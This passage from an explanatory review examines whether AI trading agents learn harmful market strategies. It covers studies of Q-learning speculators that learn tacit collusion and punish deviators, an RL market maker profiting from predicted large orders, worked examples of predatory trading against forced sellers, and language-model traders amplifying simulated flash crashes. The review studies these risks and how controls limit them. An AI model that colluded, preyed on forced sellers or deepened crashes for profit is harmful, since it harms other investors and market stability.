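The market maker did very well when the large trader was buying and lost money when it was selling. It tended to own shares in both cases, so it gained when buying pushed the price up and lost when selling pushed it down. These results are for the agent after 140 training sessions. After 246, it held about the same number of shares whether the large trader was buying or selling, but Jafree and colleagues tested the earlier version because its behaviour was closer to what they expected. The asymmetry could therefore be partly due to their choice of version.

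The large trader's costs fell. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker may have stabilised prices and need not have profited by making the large trader pay more. If the large trader paid only 0.0024% above the starting price, the price probably rose little while it bought, leaving little price movement to profit from. The market maker may have earned most of its money from the bid-ask spread, with the large trader as a steady customer.

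But the comparison does not show what the information was worth to either side. The baseline has no RL market maker, and adding a market maker normally lowers trading costs. A better baseline would include a market maker trained in the same market without the extra input. Jafree and colleagues had an uninformed market maker, but they had trained it in a market with far less volume. The large trader also traded for only 150 seconds in the tests, compared with 300 in the baseline. By the square-root law, halving an order cuts its impact by about 30%, which would explain only a small part of the fall in costs.

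So this experiment is weak evidence that RL market makers will prey on large orders. An agent may predict another trader's orders, profit from the prediction and still leave that trader better off than without the agent.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

The best-known simulation of harmful trading by RL agents is about collusion rather than false signals. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether speculators trained separately for their own profit would learn to trade less than they would under competition, so that all of them earn more.

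Their market extends a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value. Two speculators know this value in advance and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders add random orders unrelated to the value. A market maker sees only the total and sets a price, which rises with net buying. Other investors ignore news about the value and buy more when the price is low. Each speculator's profit is its order multiplied by the value minus the price.

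Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than average, each unit bought raises the price by 1, and the random orders cancel out.

| | Order of A | Order of B | Price rise | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Both hold back, as in a cartel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| A breaks ranks | 4 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 15 |

Both agents do better if they hold back, but each can gain in the short term by ordering more. If A deviates and both compete in the next period, A gives up 2 in that period. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, that loss is worth 1.9, slightly less than the 2 A gained by deviating. A second period of competition would make the deviation clearly unprofitable.

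In the example, collusion also makes prices less accurate. An accurate price would rise by 12. The price rises by 8 under competition, an error of 4, and by only 6 under a full cartel, an error of 6.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program observes the current value and the last period's price and value, and its reward is its own trading profit. The programs cannot communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped each session once the strategies had not changed for a million periods. They measured profits with an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level of a cartel.

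With little random trading and many investors who ignored the news, the average index was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, an index of 0.75 corresponds to orders of 3.5 units each. The price then rises by 7, leaving a pricing error of 5. That error is a quarter larger than under competition, although the speculators' profits are only about 10% higher.

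The index does not measure how much the programs learned, because the researchers limited each program to 15 order sizes, ranging from just below the cartel's amount to just above the competitive one (2.9 to 4.1 units in the example). Two programs that picked from this list at random would score about 0.68. The trained programs' reaction when a trader stops cooperating is stronger evidence of collusion.

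### Punishment and bad luck

Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to place a larger order for a single period. In the market with little random trading, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual. The response was weaker but still visible one period after that. They also moved the price with an artificial shock to the random orders. A tiny shock caused no reaction on average, while larger shocks of quite different sizes all caused about the same reaction. This matches a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price moves too far and then compete for a while.

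The programs reached this pattern without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both acted mostly at random, large orders earned the most. As random actions became rarer, both programs kept placing large orders and their profits fell, which gradually lowered the values in their Q-tables. Through occasional experiments, the programs then found that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. When both placed small orders, the price again moved moderately, so the situation repeated. After a strong price move, large orders still had the highest value, and placing them became the punishment.

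A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the index fell to zero. The programs still had the same list of orders, but they learned to compete once neither had any sign of what the other had done.

When there was a lot of random trading, profits stayed above the competitive level, but the other program did not react after a forced deviation. The cause was a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If a program tries a large order while the noise traders happen to be buying, the price jumps and the program loses money. It then lowers its estimate for that order so far that it stops choosing it, and the estimate stays too low because there are few new results to correct it. If the noise traders happen to be selling, the estimate becomes too high, but the program keeps choosing the order and soon corrects the mistake.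 Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. The bias affects large orders most, because the same price jump costs more on a larger order.

The researchers call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity". Over-pruning also appeared whenever few investors ignored the news, even with very little random trading. Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant less liquidity and less accurate prices.

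Each speculator earned about 54 per period whether there was little random trading or a lot. With little, nearly all of the profit came from the investors who ignored the news. With a lot, the two speculators together took 88 from those investors and 20 from the noise traders. Most of the profit is the ordinary reward for knowing the asset's value. By the model's formulas, competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, so holding back added about 5.

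### Replies and re-tests

In an opinion column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair in ordinary English, but Dou and colleagues define the term by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the stricter definition common in research on pricing algorithms, which requires punishment.

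In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the deviation. To check the test, they confirmed that it detected agents they had instructed to punish.

Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from the competitive order size to the cartel's. When one trader deviated, its rival never reacted, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Traders trained to maximize only current-period profit, which later punishment could not deter, placed even smaller orders. Tran and Yu attribute this to over-pruning. The traders stopped restricting their orders when the training also taught them what their other possible orders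 would have earned. In a market with less random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

This confirms over-pruning and casts some doubt on the punishment mechanism, but does not refute it. Dou and colleagues predict that punishment is effective only when the market includes investors who ignore the news. Tran and Yu describe a market with informed traders, noise traders and a market maker, which seems to lack such investors.

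The difference affects whether competition between developers could remove the problem. If traders hold back only because of over-pruning, a firm with a better training method can trade more, take a larger share of the profit and push the price closer to the true value, so competition might be enough. Effective punishment would remove the firm's incentive to trade more, and better learning could even strengthen the collusion. Dou and colleagues found that punishment-based collusion grew stronger when the programs could observe more of the market's history. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, a 2026 paper, likewise links unusually high joint profits to memory in agents that carry out large orders.

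Related experiments have produced broadly similar results. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, describes learning market makers that stop exploring too soon and settle on profitable but noncompetitive prices, which resembles over-pruning. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found signs of collusion among learning bidders in simulated power markets, especially where the network limited how much electricity could flow. The paper presents these results as a warning, not as conclusive evidence.

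Language models can also earn profits similar to a cartel's without colluding. Tran and Yu trained a small language model to trade against copies of itself. In one market, its profits were about 15% above the competitive level, roughly what a cartel would earn, but it had only learned to read the asset's value in its prompt and order that number of units. It did the same when it traded alone. Among the larger models they tested without further training, GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

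Many traders with the same habit can distort a market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, notes that markets can produce accurate prices even when traders are naive, as long as the traders' errors are independent. But agents trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may all make the same error.

### How much depends on the rivals

Like Mizuta's search, these experiments can show that a reward and a market are enough to produce a harmful strategy. They provide little evidence of how often it would arise, because what an agent learns depends heavily on which rivals it trains against. Tran and Yu measured this dependence in a simpler setting, where two firms repeatedly set prices for competing products. They trained the same small language model against different rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

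- Trained against its own copies, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive price and ignored what the other firm did.
- Trained against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. But when it met its own copy, neither responded to a price cut, so cutting prices was profitable.
- Trained against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of this agent kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, though in two of the four only narrowly.

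Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that last success rate is wide, from 14% to 79%. The reward in every run was the firm's own profit, and the runs in the group of nine differed only in their random numbers.

The same experiment also gives evidence on whether an agent can learn a plan that loses money at first. Starting a price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting the agent for ten periods and, after initial losses, been profitable overall. The agent did not learn this in any of the nine runs. In each, it tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn from. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one response out of ten, the agent learned to start wars on its own in all four runs. Q-learning programs, which try every price, found the price-war strategy in 49 of 50 runs with thirty times as much experience as the language model,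 but in only one of 50 with a similar amount.

This makes an agent less likely to stumble on an expensive plan, such as selling at a loss until others have to sell. It also suggests that a firm could accidentally make such a plan easier to discover by training the agent on many examples of heavy selling, perhaps to prepare it for a crisis. Those examples could give the agent experience it would rarely get by chance.

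Real rivals would also adapt to the agent. Byrd proposes replacing the fixed sentiment trader with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation makes traders ignore the feed. Jafree and colleagues plan to give the large trader defences, such as pausing when its costs rise.

In the experiments of Dou and colleagues, all the speculators adapt, but they learn together for between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of American trading hours. A firm would instead do most of its training in a private simulator, against copies of its own agent or invented rivals, and then deploy the agent against programs that other firms had trained in their own simulators. An agent that had learned to hold back when trading with its copies might then face competitors that don't hold back.

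## Stress and crashes in theory and simulation

A trader can profit from a falling price by selling early and buying back near the bottom. If permanent price impact is proportional to trade size, a trader who causes the fall alone earns nothing, because buying back pushes the price up by the same amount. Deepening a fall becomes profitable when someone else has to sell before the trader buys back.

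### Selling alongside a forced seller

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modeled how a trader can exploit another's need to sell. In their example, 40 shares should each eventually pay $140. Long-term investors will hold them only at a discount to $140 that grows by $1 with each share they hold in total. Two large traders own 8 shares each, so the investors hold 24 and the price is $116.

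One large trader then runs into financial trouble and has to sell everything. The other, the predator, knows this and acts as follows:

1. It sells its own 8 shares at the same time and the same speed as the forced seller. The price falls from $116 to $100, and both sellers get $108 a share on average.
2. When the forced seller has finished, the predator buys 8 shares back. The price rises from $100 to $108, so it pays $104 on average.
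3. It buys 2 more shares, which takes it to its limit of 10 and brings the price to $110.

| | Predator waits, then buys 2 | Predator sells 8, then buys 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $108 | $100 |
| Final price | $110 | $110 |
| Forced seller's proceeds | $896 | $864 |
| Predator's extra cash | $0 | $32 |

The predator's $32 comes entirely from the forced seller. The long-term investors as a group are no worse off, because they buy the predator's shares and sell them back at the same prices. But the price falls $10 below where it later settles.

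The predator keeps selling even when the price is below $110. It sells its last share at about $101 and can buy it back at about $100.50, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down.

None of this profit comes from the predator's own price impact. If it sold 8 shares and bought them back with no forced sale in between, it would sell and buy at the same price, $112 a share. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation. An agent can therefore profit from selling into a crisis even in a market without the weakness that Tsaknaki and colleagues built into theirs.

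Predation requires a market with little spare capital. If the other large traders have enough spare cash, they compete to buy the forced seller's shares and the price rises from the start. Competition between predators also makes the fall shallower, since each wants to buy back before the others do. In a version of the model where a third of the large traders have to sell, two predators push the price about $3.30 below its final level, while 18 predators with the same total holdings push it only about $0.30 below.

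Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that traders won't keep enough cash in reserve to prevent such episodes, because idle cash earns nothing unless a crisis sometimes lets them buy shares cheaply. In their model, traders invest so much beforehand that predation follows whenever one of them gets into trouble.

Colluding predators would sell for as long as a single predator would. They can't sustain collusion in the basic model because they don't see each other's trades, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest they might if they could monitor and punish one another. In a study by Dou and colleagues, speculators learned a similar kind of collusion in calm trading, though nobody has shown this for predation.

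### Setting off the forced sale

So far the predator has only amplified a crisis that began without it. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a falling price can also create new forced sellers, because each trader has to sell once its wealth drops below a minimum. The more failures traders expect, the more wealth each remaining trader needs to survive. In one example, a loss to a single trader can end with only that trader failing or with three others failing too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what traders expect.

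A small change to the numerical example shows how causing a forced sale could be profitable. Suppose nobody has to sell yet, but one holder of 8 shares must sell them all if the price falls to $110. Another trader, who owns no shares, borrows 8 and sells them.

- The price falls from $116 to $108, and the trader receives $896.
- The holder is now forced to sell, which takes the price to $100.
- The trader buys 8 shares for $832, returns them and keeps $64.

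This is twice the predator's earlier gain, because the trader has finished selling before the forced sale starts. If the holder could have survived a fall to $105, the trader would have bought back at the same prices it sold at and made nothing, before trading costs. A learning agent therefore gets no partial reward from this plan.

Whether the plan is profitable also depends on how the designer measures profit. A trader that started with 8 shares of its own would still collect $64 in cash, but its shares would end up worth $108 each instead of $116. If the reward counts holdings at the market price, this $64 loss cancels the cash gain. The plan is much more attractive to an agent that starts with no shares and can sell borrowed ones.

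Brunnermeier and Pedersen support the theory mostly with anecdotes about human traders. They quote a press report that Long-Term Capital Management's counterparties sold the same assets as the fund in 1998, and they cite a study that found that Chicago floor traders exploited knowledge of the fund's positions. This makes it plausible that people engage in predation, but it doesn't show that a trading program would discover it.

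### Speculators who get ahead of a trend

Even when nothing forces them to trade, trend followers can also make it profitable for others to sell early. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed that when some traders buy after price rises and sell after price falls, rational speculators may do better by trading ahead of them. These early trades can set off the trend. Economists had often assumed that rational speculators instead calm a market by buying when others sell.

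Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model with explicit prices. Suppose bad news lowers an asset's expected payoff by $12. Speculators and ordinary investors together buy 4 units for each dollar the price is below the expected payoff, and trend-followers sell 1 unit for each dollar the price fell in the previous period.

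Without speculators, the price does not change until ordinary investors hear the news, then falls by $12. The asset pays out before the trend-followers can react. If speculators hear the news a period earlier, the price immediately falls by $16. The trend-followers respond by selling 16 units in the next period, and the other traders buy those units at $4 below the expected payoff, as compensation for the risk of holding them.

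The result depends heavily on timing. Arnold and Brunner add one more round of trading before the payout and let the trend-followers react only to the latest price change. The market without speculators then has time to overshoot and falls by $15. With speculators it falls by only $12, so in this version they stabilise the price. An agent might therefore amplify a trend in one market and dampen it in another, with the same reward in both.

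### Equal volatility, different stress

De Long and colleagues assumed that speculators are rational. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, asked what happens when traders instead learn from their profits. She modeled an automated market maker, a pool of two assets that prices one against the other by a fixed formula. If a pool holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, the price of a coin is $100. When a trader spends $1,000 on coins, the pool has fewer coins and more dollars, so the price rises by about 2%.

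In each period, the price change has two parts:

Price change = β × direction of the last change + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. β is positive when trend-followers dominate and negative when most traders bet against the last move. The news is random and independent from one period to the next.

In two hypothetical markets, news typically moves the price by 1%. Trend-followers in one market add another 1% in the direction of the last move, while traders in the other push the price 1% against the last move. Both markets have volatility of about 1.4% per period, and prices fall half the time. But after a fall, the chance of another fall is 84% in the trend-following market and 16% in the other, so runs of falls last an average of 6.3 and 1.2 periods, respectively.

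Aldridge calls these runs stress, although any fall counts here, however small. If only falls larger than a typical piece of news count, and feedback is one-fifth weaker, the averages are 1.73 and 1.04 periods. The difference remains but is much smaller.

A supervisor could tell the two markets apart by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row, but not by looking at volatility, trading volume or the frequency of large losses. By Aldridge's formula, about 27 periods are enough to identify the type of market with at most a 5% chance of error if the feedback is as strong as the news, and about 2,700 are enough if it is a tenth as strong.

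### Learners that join the herd

Aldridge then added profit-seeking traders to a market that already contained trend-followers. Each new trader could choose among three preset rules: trade with the last move, trade against it, or stay out. A trader who took a position closed it one period later and paid a fee.

The average profit from trading with the trend is the price push from the trend-followers times the probability that the direction continues, minus the fee. In Aldridge's example the push is 0.3 and the fee is 0.2, measured in units of the typical size of the news. If no other profit-seeker joins, the trend continues 62% of the time and joining loses about 0.015. If they all join, it continues 72% of the time and joining earns about 0.016. Each trader who joins therefore makes joining more attractive to the rest. Betting against the trend always loses money.

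The learners adjusted how often they used each rule according to the average profit it earned. If 15% of them followed the trend at the start, that share shrank to about 1%, but if 40% did, it grew to 98%. The tipping point was an initial share of about 21%. When everyone followed the trend, runs of falling prices lasted 3.59 periods on average, compared with 2.62 when only the original trend-followers did.

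These learners lengthen stress while pursuing profit, but none learned to worsen a fall in order to gain from it. Each is too small to affect the market, and Aldridge proves that the traders' own impact cancels out of their expected profits. The learners also only chose among three trading strategies that she supplied, rather than working out their own.

The finding also depends on the asset having no outside value. Nothing in the model pulls the price back after a long fall, so a trader who buys cheaply has no reason to expect a recovery. Real pools usually have an outside price that anchors their own. If a coin is cheaper in the pool than on another exchange, traders can buy it in the pool and sell it elsewhere. Aldridge acknowledges that this trading could provide the missing resistance, and it would be important to know how much of it would prevent the herd from forming.

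### When market makers leave

In another version, market makers take the other side of some of the trend-followers' trades and earn a spread. When there are no profit-seeking trend-followers, the market makers shorten the average run of falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00. But they lose money if the trend continues too often after they trade against it.

In Aldridge's example, market makers leave when the capital of the profit-seeking trend-followers reaches 0.51, on the same scale as the original herd of 0.3. The average run of falls then lengthens from 3.00 periods to 3.37. The market makers don't return when this capital falls just below 0.51, because their departure has made trends more persistent and trading against those trends riskier. Returning becomes profitable only when the capital falls below 0.21.

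Both thresholds assume that every market maker responds to the same expected profit. In a simulation where the traders adjusted gradually, the market makers left at about 0.6 and returned at about 0.1.

According to the model's formulas, the market makers' departure also raises the profit-seeking trend-followers' average earnings before fees from 0.200 to 0.211 per unit. Aldridge's traders are too small to cause the departure on purpose. A single large agent near the threshold might have a reason to push the market makers out, but testing whether the gain covers the cost would require adding a trader of that size to the model.

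### What the market data show

Aldridge compared the theory with hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. If trend-following dominated, the variance of two-hour price changes would be more than double that of one-hour changes. The ratio of the two-hour variance to double the one-hour variance was between 1.010 and 1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1. The data therefore show no net feedback from hour to hour.

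Hours with losses of more than 2% did cluster, in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if each hour were independent. Aldridge attributes this to quiet and turbulent periods in the news, which her model leaves out. Feedback could still exist during particular crises or within a few minutes, and an average over two years of hourly data might not reveal it. But so far, these prices do not support the long runs of stress that the model produces.

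The prices come from a companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), which trained three types of RL agent on them. The "rational" agent had extra penalties for risk and frequent trading. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for following recent price trends, and the "manipulator" received one for trading a lot. These names describe the rewards the researchers wrote, so the manipulator did not discover manipulation by itself, and there was nobody for it to mislead.

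None of the agents could have learned to cause a crisis, because they were price-takers that trained separately on recorded data. They could hold the asset or stay out of it but could not sell borrowed coins, so the best they could do in a crash was avoid losing money. The reward also penalized holding the asset during market stress.

The herd-follower had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while the manipulator had the fewest but longest. Stress means large losses for the agent's own strategy, not for the market. Aldridge shows that much of the herd-follower's result could be due to the rules of the exercise. An agent that responds to the last price move and sells half of its maximum holding after each fall holds nothing after two falls, so its losses cannot last longer.

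The evidence for the ranking is weak. Aldridge and colleagues say in one place that they averaged five training runs per agent, and in another that the results come from one run each, judged by eye. On two of the three cryptocurrencies, one version of the rational agent learned never to invest. The researchers present the differences as hypotheses for later tests, and the results can support little more than that.

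### Language-model traders in a simulated crash

A much more detailed crash simulation uses language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, how they would trade 300 shares in various situations. Some prompts included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold when the prompt included the report, and Luna sold in 77% of those cases. Nearly every sale covered the whole position.

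The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

Wang and Saxena then simulated hundreds of traders that followed these recorded answers. Each held 300 shares of a stock worth $100 and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above that. The market became thinner as volatility increased, so a sale of the same size moved the price further.

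The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% within the hour. The headline caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek traders, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. Four hundred traders own 120,000 shares, and selling that many steadily over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%. The traders caused a larger fall because they all sold within four minutes.

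DeepSeek traders also amplified a crash started by a large outside sale. The sale, designed to resemble the American flash crash of May 2010, pushed the price down by 9.2% on its own. With 400 DeepSeek traders the price fell by 17.3%, and with 800 it fell by 23.7%. With 400 Gemini traders it fell by only 10.8%, and Luna traders had no effect, so the danger depends on how each model reacts to falling prices.

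The traders did not try to profit from any of this. In the outside crash, the 400 DeepSeek traders sold two-thirds of their shares at least 5% below value, and their investors ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. Whoever sold the stock short before posting the fake headline could profit. A profit-seeking agent could exploit traders that all sell on the same signal, much like the forced sellers in the theory of predatory trading.

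### How far the simulated crashes depend on the set-up

The market in this experiment is thin, which makes large falls easier. When Wang and Saxena doubled the buying power of the traders who respond to value, the outside crash shrank from 9.2% to 4.6%. The 400 DeepSeek traders still nearly doubled the fall, to 8.6%, but the resulting crisis was much less severe than before.

Timing matters even more for the headline. When each trader had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, 400 traders caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but with 600 the figure rose back to 97%. Mixing all three models reduced the depth of the outside crash to 12.8%, because a third of the traders then behaved like Luna and did not sell in response to price.

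The recorded answers do not seem to have caused the result. In a smaller check, Luna made fresh decisions in response to prices that its simulated traders had moved. Two hundred traders crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same number as with the recorded answers.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to set its traders' behaviour. Its 500 simulated runs include momentum traders, market makers and contrarians, whose buying after deep falls brings about the recovery. The traders follow rules and do not learn from profit, so the simulation cannot show whether traders trained for profit would learn to prolong the fall.

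### What hard limits did

Wang and Saxena tested several ways to contain the damage. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped a trader once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. A separate rule blocked all the traders from placing new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute. They also modelled the trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek traders.

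| | Fake headline | Steady outside sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language-model traders | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Traders without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits kept traders from amplifying the outside crash because traders had to stop before their sales could deepen it. The limits worked less well against the headline because traders sold before losing anything, and 6% of runs with the headline still ended in a crash.

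The limits worked by stopping trades. When Wang and Saxena instead used stop-loss orders that sold after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales triggered other traders' stop-loss orders, which triggered still more. Brunnermeier and Pedersen had warned of a related danger, that traders who know about someone else's rigid selling rule may exploit it.

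These tests leave out agents that profit from the fall, such as one that sold short before the headline. A loss limit would not stop such an agent.

### An experiment that would test the fear

None of the public evidence described so far shows an RL agent learning to trigger or deepen a crash because doing so was profitable. Firms or central banks may have run an experiment that showed this without it becoming widely known.

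The closest result comes from *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis* (2019), in which an RL agent had to sell 500,000 shares. When it was the only large seller, it took about 20 days. When a competitor was selling the same amount at a steady daily rate, the agent learned to sell everything in the first two days, which left the competitor to sell at the lower price. This resembles the first stage of predatory trading. But the agent had to sell anyway, its objective included avoiding risk, and the published result does not show it buying the shares back.

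In *Stock price formation*, Lussange and Bourgeois-Gironde (2019) simulated a market in which each RL trader learned both to forecast prices and to trade through a common order book. They found that the traders' learning rates, and how strongly they followed trends or underlying value, affected the market's stability. This makes it more plausible that learning can destabilise prices, but it does not show an agent learning that instability is profitable.

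A direct test could use a less predictable version of the forced-sale example. The simulated market would need buyers who respond to value, market makers who can withdraw, and holders who must sell when their losses become too large. Their limits and the market's depth should change from run to run, so that the agent cannot memorise one profitable sequence, as Mizuta's program could.

The agent would start with no holdings and have to finish with none. It could buy, sell, or borrow shares to sell, and its reward would be its trading profit after costs. The designer should not supply a "cause a crash" action or tell the agent where the forced sales begin. The agent would see only information a real trader could obtain.

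After training, the researchers could run each market twice with the same random events, once with the agent and once without. Three comparisons would separate the possible behaviours:

- In runs where a crisis would have happened anyway, the agent's earnings would show whether it had learned to profit from stress.
- The difference in the depth or length of those crises would show whether it amplified them.
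- In runs with no outside shock, extra crises in the version with the agent would show that it caused them.

An agent might cause crises by accident, for example by selling too much after a poor forecast. To test for this, the researchers should train a second group of agents in the same market but calculate their rewards as if the forced sales had never happened. These agents could still trigger forced sales, but would earn nothing from the extra fall in price. If only the agents that receive the full profit learn to push holders over their limits, they learned to do so because they profited from the crisis.

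The experiment would need many training runs to show how often the behaviour arises. Researchers could vary the agent's capital, the depth of the market and the distance to the first forced sale. They should also test the trained agents against traders that were not in their training, including some that learn to keep more cash or hide their limits. It would be much less worrying if the agents found the strategy only when forced sales were a few small trades away than if they found it in a deep market where they first had to lose money for a long time.

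## Automated traders in regulated markets: crises and manipulation cases

Automated programs have traded in regulated markets for decades, and there are records of how they behaved in crashes and how some of them manipulated prices. People designed nearly all the recorded strategies, so the records are better evidence of whether a weakness exists and how profitable it is than of whether a learning agent would find it.

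### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to an investor trying to protect its shares against a fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

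High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were the first to buy many of these contracts. The joint report gives their trades almost minute by minute:

| New York time | Fast traders | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Bought, until they held about 3,300 contracts | Falling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Sold about 2,000 more than they bought, while trading nearly 140,000 | Fell about 3% |
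| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Bought about 200 more than they sold, while trading over 27,000 | Fell a further 1.7% |
| From 2:45:28 | Trading paused for five seconds | Soon began to recover |

The fast traders' net sales were small. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the selling program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The fast traders also traded the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect, and this raised the volume that the program was following. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with a 9% target sells 900 in the next minute. If fast traders resell to each other until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's warning that high volume is not a reliable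 sign of liquidity when prices are volatile.

Somebody had given the selling program a careless rule, so it amplified a fall that was costing its own user money. The official account doesn't suggest that any program had learned to profit from making the crash worse. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, some people in the industry doubted that one sale could explain so much.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The accounts normally held few contracts for long, and this remained true when sellers needed buyers who would hold tens of thousands. An earlier draft concluded that the high-frequency traders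 had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. A program can therefore amplify market stress without changing how it trades, which makes the danger hard to see in advance.

### Fast traders in other extreme moves

A single crash cannot show how high-frequency traders usually behave. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) studies the 0.1% of 10-second intervals with the largest price moves, using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that label the trades of high-frequency firms.

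On average, the fast traders supplied liquidity during these moves. When other traders were selling heavily, the fast traders bought more than they sold, which slowed the fall. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders caused extreme moves. But when several stocks had extreme moves at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

A firm that buys one falling stock can spread its risk over many others. If they all fall together, its losses add up and it may reach its risk limit, so it has reason to stop buying or start selling. This is a plausible explanation for the reversal that doesn't require a learned preference for crises. A reassuring average can therefore hide the cases that matter most to a financial regulator.

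*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) also provides evidence of stabilising behaviour. The study separated lasting price changes from temporary errors and found that fast traders generally traded in the direction of the lasting changes and against the errors, including on the most volatile days. However, Nasdaq's data cover ordinary volatility far better than severe crashes, and neither study shows how the firms' programs were built.

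### Trading against funds that have to sell

Data on mutual funds provide better evidence of predatory trading against forced sellers than the anecdotes about Long-Term Capital Management do. *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Mutual-Fund Distress?* (Chen, Hanson and colleagues, 2008) examines mutual funds whose investors were withdrawing large amounts. Such a fund has to sell shares to repay them, and outsiders can partly predict which shares because funds publish their holdings.

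The researchers found that hedge funds that bet on both rising and falling shares earned significantly more in months when a larger part of the mutual-fund industry was in distress. They also found that short interest, the number of borrowed shares that traders have sold, rose in individual stocks before distressed funds sold them. The higher earnings could have come from buying cheaply after the sales, which would help the market, but the rise in short interest suggests that traders sold beforehand. Bad news about a company could also explain this pattern, by causing both the short selling and the withdrawals from funds that own it.

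Later studies measured the effect more directly:

- Shive and Yun (2013), in *Are mutual funds sitting ducks?*, predicted each stock's mutual-fund trades from the flow of investors' money. Ahead of a predicted trade worth 1% of a stock's volume, the class of institutions that includes hedge funds traded 0.29% to 0.45% of volume in the same direction. The hedge funds that did this more also earned higher returns.
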